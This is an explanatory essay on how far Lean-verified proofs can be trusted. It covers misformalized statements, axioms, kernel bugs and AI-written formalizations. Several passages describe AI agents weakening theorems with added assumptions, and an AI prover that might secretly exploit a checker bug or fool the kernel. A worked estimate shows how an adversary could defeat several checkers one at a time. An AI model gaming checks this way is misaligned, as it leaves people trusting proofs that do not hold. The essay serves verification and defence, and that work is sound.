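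The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, and a user cannot ignore that step. *Validating a Lean Proof*, by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, warns that a dishonest author could use Lean's flexibility to change how Lean interprets a statement. The kernel would then correctly accept a proof of a different statement.

### From Automath and LCF to Lean

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started the Automath project in Eindhoven in 1967. Automath already treated statements as types and proofs as objects. In the 1970s Bert van Benthem Jutting used it to check a whole textbook by Edmund Landau, which builds the real and complex numbers from axioms about whole numbers. De Bruijn wanted the checker to be simple enough for a sceptic to write another one. Logicians now say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small,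 separate program can check.

Automath users had to write out nearly all of a proof themselves. In the early 1970s Robin Milner, a computer scientist then at Stanford, built a system called LCF that could construct parts of a proof on command, but long proofs filled the computer's memory. Milner's group in Edinburgh then designed a programming language, ML, in which "theorem" was a protected type. Only a few functions, which carried out the basic rules of the logic, could create a theorem. Users could write any program to search for proofs, but it had to call those functions to get a theorem, so the system could safely throw away the proof and keep the result. HOL Light and Isabelle, the proof assistants that checked Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, follow this design.

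Lean has tactics, as LCF did, but it keeps the proof terms, as Automath did. Keeping them takes more memory, but it lets other people check the same proof later with a different kernel. De Moura had earlier created Z3, an automatic solver that helped Microsoft catch thousands of software defects. In slides from June, Lean FRO (2026) explains that Z3's proofs about whole programs were too brittle because a minor edit to the program could break them. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic search with proofs that people guide step by step.

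### Axioms and "sorry"

A proof can also appeal to axioms, and Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians group related objects and treat each group as one thing, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one, without a rule for which. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

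Most mathematicians use all three principles routinely, and Mathlib depends on them.

Users can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`. The programming blog overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces Lean with a theorem in this unfinished state:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

In Lean, people can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which lets them plan a long proof and fill in the parts later. But `sorry` can also replace a proof of a false statement such as 2 = 3, because Lean treats it as an axiom, `sorryAx`, that supplies an object of any type. Lean prints a warning where the gap occurs, but a theorem elsewhere that relies on the unfinished one still gets the blue double check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a completed proof.

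Users can also declare axioms of their own. Lean accepts these two lines:

```
axiom fermat : FermatLastTheorem
theorem my_proof : FermatLastTheorem := fermat
```

The kernel correctly accepts them, since Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the assumption that it is true. A reader can expose the trick by typing `#print axioms my_proof`, which lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Here the list contains `fermat`. An unfinished proof anywhere in the chain would add `sorryAx`. For `and_swap`, Lean reports that the theorem depends on no axioms.

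An extra axiom can have a legitimate purpose, such as assuming an important earlier theorem that nobody has formalized yet. In a discussion on Lean's public forum, Rute (2025) would not rule this out, but warned that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Some proofs of large calculations use an axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler`. With this axiom, a compiled program does the calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it, so separate checkers cannot confirm it.

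The list of axioms is specific to one proof in one version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an unchanged line about even numbers that depends on two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in Lean 4.36.0. The newer version finds a different proof of a fact that the line uses, but the theorem still means the same thing.

If Lean accepts a proof and lists only the three standard axioms, then the formal statement follows from those axioms by the rules of Lean's logic, provided the checker is sound. The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended.

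### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, who two years earlier had objected to Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, asked the Lean community to check a proof of his own. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about what they called liquid vector spaces, as part of an effort to use algebraic tools to study the real numbers. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts", as de Moura quotes him.

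Johan Commelin led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team project that formalized the proof. The team took about six months to finish the part that worried Scholze, and completed the whole theorem in July 2022. The proof needed only minor corrections, and the team found ways to simplify it. According to de Moura, they did this without fully understanding the proof. This was possible because a contributor who took on one lemma needed to understand only its statement and the statements of the results it used. Scholze, who did understand the proof, called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

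### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Kevin Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, starting from results that number theorists knew by the end of the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of the whole theorem, which dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote in 11 days.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, helped build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a tree of statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent proves one statement by assuming the statements directly below it, while other agents work on those. When the last open statement at the bottom has a proof, everything above it is complete too.

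According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans set some priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The final code contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. It follows a 1995 account of the proof by Wiles and Taylor, in which a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce an elliptic curve with impossible properties.

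Claude's agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample. These reviews saved time, but the final theorem did not depend on them, because a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of the false lemma. The theorem also did not depend on the intermediate definitions being correct. If Claude had misdefined a modular form, for example, some lemmas would have meant something other than their names suggest. But the final statement mentions only whole numbers, powers and equality, so its meaning would not have changed, and a proof of it that the kernel accepted would still have been valid. People can therefore rely on the result after reading only that statement, which is one line out of 13 million.

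On the evening of 17 August, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved. A Claude agent told the team that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had checked each proof separately, so two lemmas could in principle have relied on each other. The team recompiled every piece outside the platform, then built the whole tree as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the theorem depended on `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the standard three. A separate kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof.

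Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. As he recounts in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, taking nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib does. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the check, but few mathematicians have a computer that large.

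In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard wrote that the work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, since he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right. He also noticed that Claude's argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, which is enough because others had already formalized a proof for the smaller odd primes. He was impressed that AI systems could formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics so quickly.

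The proof is hard to use for anything else. Anthropic asked Claude to compare it with Buzzard's project, and Claude judged that its own proof was not readable as mathematics. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving the code to a version of Lean three releases newer meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually. Buzzard still plans to write a version of the modern proof that people can explore.

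Other formal proofs have since reached a similar size. In November, the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The formalization has about 16 million lines, Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with about 17 million lines, followed the same month.

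### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask when someone claims that a proof "is checked in Lean":

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that the author claims?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

Buzzard was responding to OpenAI's October release, in which about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Nobody had yet worked through the questions for many of these papers, although he had no reason to expect failures. Only a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean can compare the formal statement with the paper. For about 38 papers, the code did not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

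Compiling the code makes Lean build all the proof terms and pass them to the kernel. This can be risky, because Lean files may contain programs that run during compilation and could, for instance, delete a user's files. Buzzard put the Fermat code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, before trying to compile it.

Code that compiles may still prove a statement other than the intended one or rely on extra axioms. Comparator, a tool from Lean FRO, guards against both. Someone the reader trusts writes the statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof terms. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement is identical to the trusted one and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then checks the proof with the kernel again. Buzzard used it on the Fermat proof.

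A flaw in the kernel could defeat all of these checks. In its manual, Lean FRO puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends comparator for high-risk cases. Comparator can also run nanoda, a kernel that other programmers wrote in a different language, so that a false proof would have to get past both kernels.

*The Footprint Moved* describes how the owners of a small website asked similar questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Each of six different kernels accepted all 26 files. However, two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

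## Does the formal statement say what people think it says?

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the theorem an author had in mind. That theorem exists only in prose or in the author's head, and the kernel has access to neither. Even with a better kernel, a person would have to make the comparison.

In the Xena Project post that contains his four questions, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. Slightly rearranged, it is:

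```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Mathlib's version avoids this by requiring a, b and c to be nonzero.

Lean compiles the false version without an error because these lines only define a statement and do not prove it. People usually discover a mistake like this when they try to prove the statement, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of something false. But an AI system that tried to settle this version could return a valid disproof, which a careless reader might mistake for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

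### Mistakes that make a theorem easier

Mistakes that weaken a statement are more dangerous, because the proof then goes through. The course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* include an example much like this one:

```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (isPrime : p.Prime) (isFour : p = 4) : Odd p := by
  rw [isFour] at isPrime
  norm_num at isPrime
```

The theorem assumes both that p is prime and that p = 4. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is what logicians call vacuous. Anyone who read only its name would think that Lean had confirmed a fact about primes. The proof substitutes 4 for p, which turns the first assumption into the false claim that 4 is prime. Anything follows from a false claim, so the same two tactics would also prove that p is greater than a million.

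The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a long file it may be spread over several assumptions or depend on a definition elsewhere. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, warns of inconsistent variables declared before the theorem, where a reader may not look.

Lean's conventions can also change what a formula means. A function in Lean has to give a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib sets 1/0 and log 0 equal to 0, which Lean users call junk values. The equation 1/x = 0 has no solution in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 satisfies it. If a conjecture says that an equation has a solution, a prover might "solve" it at a point where the original formula is undefined.

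Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents small files showing that Lean can accept a theorem that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. One file proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with only one number, so all numbers are equal. Another proves it after redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1. A third proves that 1 is prime, using a definition that omits the requirement that a prime be at least 2. Lean and a separate kernel accepted all three, and none used a suspicious axiom. Only a person who read the definitions would notice anything wrong.

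### How much does somebody have to read?

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, but other statements depend on concepts that Mathlib does not have yet. *Accelerating mathematics* says that hundreds of modern definitions are missing.

The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, needs a definition of the cycle class map. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of Lean beyond Mathlib. Those lines don't prove the conjecture, but a mistake in any of the definitions could make the formal statement false or much too easy to prove.

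Specialists can sometimes check a long statement like this. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of another Millennium problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the formal statement matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The formalization has about a million lines. OpenAI had not released the accompanying 1,147-page prose proof, and the physicists did not claim to understand it fully. They could vouch for the statement without understanding the proof, since checking the proof was left to the kernel.

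### The classification of finite simple groups

In the largest formalization so far, AI agents wrote most of the statements too. A group is a collection of transformations in which doing two in a row gives another, and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. By the classification theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

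The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but it had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with another 1,221 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a formal proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

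*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Axiom first drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which agents claimed from a public list. Some agents split theorems into lemmas or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed a missing result could pass that work to another agent, and human mathematicians dealt with the worst obstacles.

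Agents soon began to add assumptions to theorems, which made them weaker than the ones the project needed. The article compares this to an engineer who has to show that a bridge can carry heavy lorries, and who first assumes that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid proofs of the weaker statements. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions, and the main harm was wasted time. The final theorem was never at risk, since it contains no such assumption, and nobody could use a weakened lemma to prove it without first proving whatever the lemma assumed.

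Most of the errors the project found in the literature were typos, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but Axiom lists 34 more notable departures from the published record. Aschbacher and Smith claimed in one lemma that two quantities are always equal. An agent found that the equality fails for the group SL₂(5), where one quantity is 1 instead of the required 2. The lemma is true with an inequality instead, but a later argument used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

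The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 work on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which determines what a group can be from part of its internal structure. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups from one family produces only simple groups from the same family. An agent showed that the operation can turn PSL₂(49) into PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. This invalidated Walter's proof but not the theorem. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and its agents used an idea Solomon published in 1976 to prove a new theorem that repaired the proof. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter repair that does not need the new theorem.

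The formal statement of the classification is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. The file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that determine the statement's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. As of 12 November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully, and Axiom's repository lists the review as a self-assessment. Buzzard wrote that Axiom's proof of the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is right.

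A checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence against one kind of mistake in the theorem's own definitions, though this sounds circular. The formal theorem is that every finite simple group has the same structure as some group on the list. If the definition of the Monster accidentally described a different group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. The same goes for each of the other sporadic groups.

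The argument does not work for mistakes that make the list too long. Extra groups that are not simple would leave the theorem true. Someone could rule them out by proving that every group on the list is simple, as the agents did for the Monster on 10 October. But if the definition of one family was so loose that it covered every finite simple group, the list would contain exactly the right groups and the theorem would be almost trivial. The length of the proof is some evidence against this, since agents that made convenient assumptions would probably have found such a shortcut too, but reading the 5,600 lines would provide much better evidence.

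Buzzard's argument also relies on experts having already believed the classification. With an open conjecture, nobody knows in advance that the intended statement is true. If an AI system quickly proves a formal version, one explanation is that the formal version is easier than the conjecture.

### OpenAI's October release

That possibility applies to hundreds of results in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, so some articles give the total as 719. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* reports that a sign error invalidated the argument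 of one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had come with Lean code.

The counts of formalized results differ more. Buzzard says about 45% of the papers have some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have been formalized. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative who said that about 50% of the results were released without full verification.

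These figures measure different things. One formal theorem can support several papers in a family, which may be why there are more papers with code than theorems. A paper can also come with code for a lemma but not for its main result. OpenAI has continued to add formalizations, so the count also depends on its date. By any of these counts, at least about half of the results came without a complete formal proof, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that each of the ten results OpenAI published in August had one.

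Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the October proofs to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs that had not been formalized, which were the majority. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

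A paper's Lean code may not state its main theorem, so a listing that says a paper has code can easily mislead readers. About 13% of the 290 results with code come from such papers. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, without any restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself, but which is not the conjecture.

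Such gaps are harder to spot in obscure theorems. In the forum discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that a famous conjecture has a well-known statement to compare with the Lean code, while a theorem from a preprint may be stated nowhere else. Even if the author is cooperative, an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean code matches the preprint's statement.

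### Erdős problems with an easy version

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and AI systems have solved many of them. Most need few definitions, so they are easy to formalize. But Erdős did not always state them carefully, and a faithful formalization includes any mistake in the original.

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, and it returned a proof in Lean. The problem starts with a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of their powers, using each power of each number at most once. Each starting number d must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

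If 1 counts as a power of each number, the proof is short. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Suppose the powers already on the list can make every total up to their sum S. If the next power N is at most S + 1, including it extends this to every total up to S + N. So it is enough to show that S is at least N − 1 at each step. By the usual formula for adding up powers, the powers of d below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the starting numbers d, these sums total at least N − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.

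In a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, Erdős excluded 1 as a power. Without the 1s, S can be less than N − 1 and the argument fails. Two later papers by Erdős left out this restriction, apparently by accident. Aristotle's proof was valid, and its formal statement matched a question Erdős had written down, but the question that had seemed hard was the one that excluded 1.

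A test at Google suggests that this is common. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues ran the AI system Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the prose answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant. An AI system that works on hundreds of problems will tend to succeed on the ones with flawed wording, so misstated problems will make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the original list.

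### How often are AI translations faithful?

Measuring how often autoformalized statements compile is easy, but people have to judge whether they are faithful to the originals. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, 2025) re-examined a standard collection of 488 competition problems, each stated both in prose and formally. The two versions did not match in more than half of the problems.

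The researchers also had AI systems translate each prose problem into Lean and then prove the result. Earlier papers had reported success rates of up to 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would suggest about 67% for both steps together. On the original benchmark, the best combination solved no more than 40% of the problems as stated in prose. It solved 70% after the researchers corrected the benchmark, so much of the shortfall came from mistakes in the benchmark itself.

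People make such mistakes too. In *ReForm*, Guoxin Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts review 859 formal statements and found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of those that human experts had written. Both studies used competition and textbook problems, and AI systems have improved since. Research-level statements are probably harder to translate, because they more often need new definitions.

Even a small error rate produces many wrong statements when a system translates in bulk. Goedel-Prover formalized 1.64 million problems to train its AI prover. If 97% of the translations were faithful, about 49,000 would still be wrong. Some mistranslations do little harm as training data, but a mistranslation of a research paper's main theorem undermines the paper's main claim.

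### Ways to check a statement

The safest approach is to use definitions that people have already reviewed. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers asks for problems that need little beyond Mathlib, with at most about a page of extra definitions, and reviews each problem before adding it. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems run by Google DeepMind, invites people to report and fix misstated ones. Tau Ceti also uses AI reviewers instructed to look for misformalizations and vacuous statements. This saves a lot of human time, but an AI reviewer may misunderstand a definition in the same way as the AI that wrote it.

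Comparator confirms that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a trusted file, so its result is useful only if that file states the intended theorem. For Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, the trusted statement came from Mathlib, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. OpenAI's repository contains a Comparator file for the paper on Lech's conjecture, but the theorem in it is Corollary 5.4, so a proof could pass the check without establishing the paper's main result. Someone other than the claimant should therefore write the file, or at least read it.

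Test lemmas are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. A correct definition of "prime" should make 2, 3 and 5 prime but not 1 or 4, and a proof of each takes a line or two. These lemmas would have exposed Sonny's false definition, but test lemmas catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. A theorem is vacuous if nothing meets all its assumptions, as with `primes_are_odd`, so one can test for this by looking for an example that does. This test makes sense for a final theorem but not for every lemma, because a proof by contradiction needs vacuous lemmas, such as those about the impossible elliptic curve in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

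Two people can also formalize the same theorem separately and compare the results. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a human-written statement of the classification in an older version of Lean, and defines most of the sporadic groups by a few generating elements and the equations they satisfy. Someone could now prove, one group at a time, that these definitions agree with Tau Ceti's. Proving the two complete theorems equivalent would not be enough, because any two true statements are equivalent. Once both have proofs, Lean can confirm this in one line, even if one of them is an unrelated theorem like `primes_are_odd`.

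Older theorems have plenty of formal versions to compare. *Formalizing 100 Theorems* lists nine proof assistants with a proof that certain primes are sums of two squares. But if everyone works from the same faulty text, as with Erdős problem 124, all their versions will have the same fault.

Finally, an AI system that has not seen the original can translate the formal statement back into prose, and a mathematician who does not know Lean can compare the translation with the original. This takes little effort and catches many plain errors, but it might miss Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A literal translation would be that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n from 3 upwards. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, so they would read this as the correct theorem. The AI system might also recognize the name `FermatsLastTheorem` and write "positive"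 because the theorem is usually stated that way. Replacing the name with a meaningless label would make that less likely, but the reader would still have to ask whether "natural numbers" includes 0.

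## Can the checker be wrong or be fooled?

People who have read a formal statement and found it correct still depend on a program to check the proof. Lean's kernel is small, but it can still have bugs, and in July 2026 it accepted an incorrect proof. So did an older version of nanoda, the separate kernel that users run to catch such failures.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof, written in Lean with AI help. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

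Three days later Kiran Gopinathan cut the code down to a short proof of `False`, Lean's statement of a contradiction, and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix an hour after the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO reviewed the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. Because anything follows from a contradiction, someone could have used the bug to "prove" the conjecture as easily as to disprove it, so the episode was not evidence either way.

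The two kernels had failed for unrelated reasons. When the official kernel processed certain complicated definitions, one part could drop out before being type-checked. nanoda did check that part, but a bug in its older version left a name unverified in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof combined the two bugs, so that the old nanoda wrongly accepted the part the official kernel skipped.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs, which would explain why two came to light so close together.

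According to the release notes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug also worked against comparator, the tool Lean FRO recommends for checking proofs that might be malicious. Comparator protects the statement and the list of axioms from tampering, but it relies on a kernel to check the proof. Users who ran comparator with a current version of nanoda were safe.

The bug was in the kernel, not in Lean's logic. The rules of the logic require the check that the kernel left out, and a few lines of code fixed the bug. A proof of `False` that obeyed all the rules would be far more serious, because every correct kernel would have to accept it, but nobody has found one.

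The bug could only be triggered through metaprogramming, in which a user's program passes definitions straight to the kernel. Definitions normally go through Lean's elaborator first, which would have caught the error. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura called this misguided. An attacker can bypass the elaborator in other ways, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

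### Bug hunting with AI

According to Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, which describes a Lean kernel written in Lean, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. The developers of Lean 4 added features to make the kernel faster, and these introduced some bugs. Carneiro found one while trying to prove that his own kernel was correct.

People found kernel bugs faster in 2026, with help from AI systems. Patrick Hulin found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, three days before Kumar published. Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already do worse things, so Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) did not count the bug as a new danger. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI system specialized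 in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the problems as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of them could have passed a comparator check that used the official kernel alone, and nanoda caught them all.

Other proof assistants had the same trouble. In 2026, AI-assisted searches found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq), an older system with a logic similar to Lean's.

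Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a screenshot of a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the company found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The bug was in a low-level function for cutting up text, and Trail of Bits stressed that it was not a kernel soundness bug. But a mathematician who looked only at the check marks could not have told this proof from a valid one.

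All of these people were looking for bugs on purpose. The greater worry is an AI agent that cannot prove a theorem and exploits a bug instead, without telling anyone. In December, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. He is well placed to hear of such cases, but he could not know of any that nobody had noticed. Training that rewards a prover for accepted proofs also rewards it for fooling the kernel, just as training with an AI grader rewards fooling the grader.

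### Keeping the proof away from the checker

A malicious program that runs while Lean compiles a file might interfere with the kernel's memory or alter the trusted statement. Comparator's sandbox guards against this by letting out only an exported text file, which the kernel outside the sandbox reads but never runs.

Reservoir's *Comparator* warns users not to compile the submitted proof before running the tool, because compiling it could let it change the statement they meant to check. Comparator also avoids opening Lean's compiled files outside the sandbox, because Lean loads them directly into memory and a carefully corrupted one could be used for an attack.

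The sandbox can also have bugs. Reservoir's instructions include a precaution against a known weakness in the sandboxing tool, which a later version of Linux is due to fix. Lean FRO says users still have to assume that the sandbox is secure, that Lean's logic is sound, and that the statement in the trusted file is honest. They also have to assume that no single bug affects every kernel they use.

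Since October, Lean has included a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its stricter setting, `--paranoid`, adds four more kernels and a version of the official one that stops if something corrupts its memory. The separate kernels cannot yet handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

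### Why three checkers may not give one in a million

Using several kernels works well against honest mistakes because, as Hindustan Times puts it, a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Suppose three checkers each accept 1 in 100 wrong proofs, and their failures are unrelated. Out of a million proofs with honest mistakes, the first checker accepts 10,000, the second accepts 100 of those, and the third accepts 1 of the 100.

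But an AI system that can run the checkers itself may make a million attempts. If each attempt is a fresh wrong proof, the chance that at least one gets past all three checkers is about 63%. The system can do much better by working on one checker at a time. On average, it needs 100 attempts per checker to find a mistake that the checker misses. If it can then combine the three mistakes in a proof that every checker accepts, it has needed about 300 attempts (100 + 100 + 100) instead of a million (100 × 100 × 100).

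Exploiting mistakes in several checkers with a single proof takes extra work and may be impossible, since each checker might reject what the others wrongly accept. Kumar's proof shows that it can be done with two checkers.

Checkers can also share mistakes. If half of each checker's failures are shared by all three, then all three accept at least 1 in 200 wrong proofs, rather than one in a million. A small example of a shared mistake occurred in July. Carneiro's kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because he had closely followed the official code for that part, so using both kernels effectively checked that part only once.

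The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, has some data on whether different checkers make the same mistakes. It runs 36 checkers, including ones in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven of the checkers accept none of them. The other nine make 29 wrong acceptances in total, six of them for the same proof. The six checkers that accept that proof use five programming languages, so writing a checker in a different language does not protect it from misapplying the same subtle rule, although some of the six appear to be versions of one another. The official kernel and nanoda accept none of the 97, but the collection includes tests for bugs that their developers have already fixed, so this result is only weak evidence that they have no undiscovered bugs.

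### Checkers with a proof of their own

Searching for a wrong proof that a checker accepts can't show that none exists, so Breitner wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a contradiction. On 30 July he asked Claude to build something slightly different, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. This would have guaranteed each accepted proof separately. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, and Breitner gave it up.

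Breitner's next kernel, con-leche, needs to be justified only once, for the checker as a whole. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his close supervision. Con-leche was ready in time for the Lean community to use it on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

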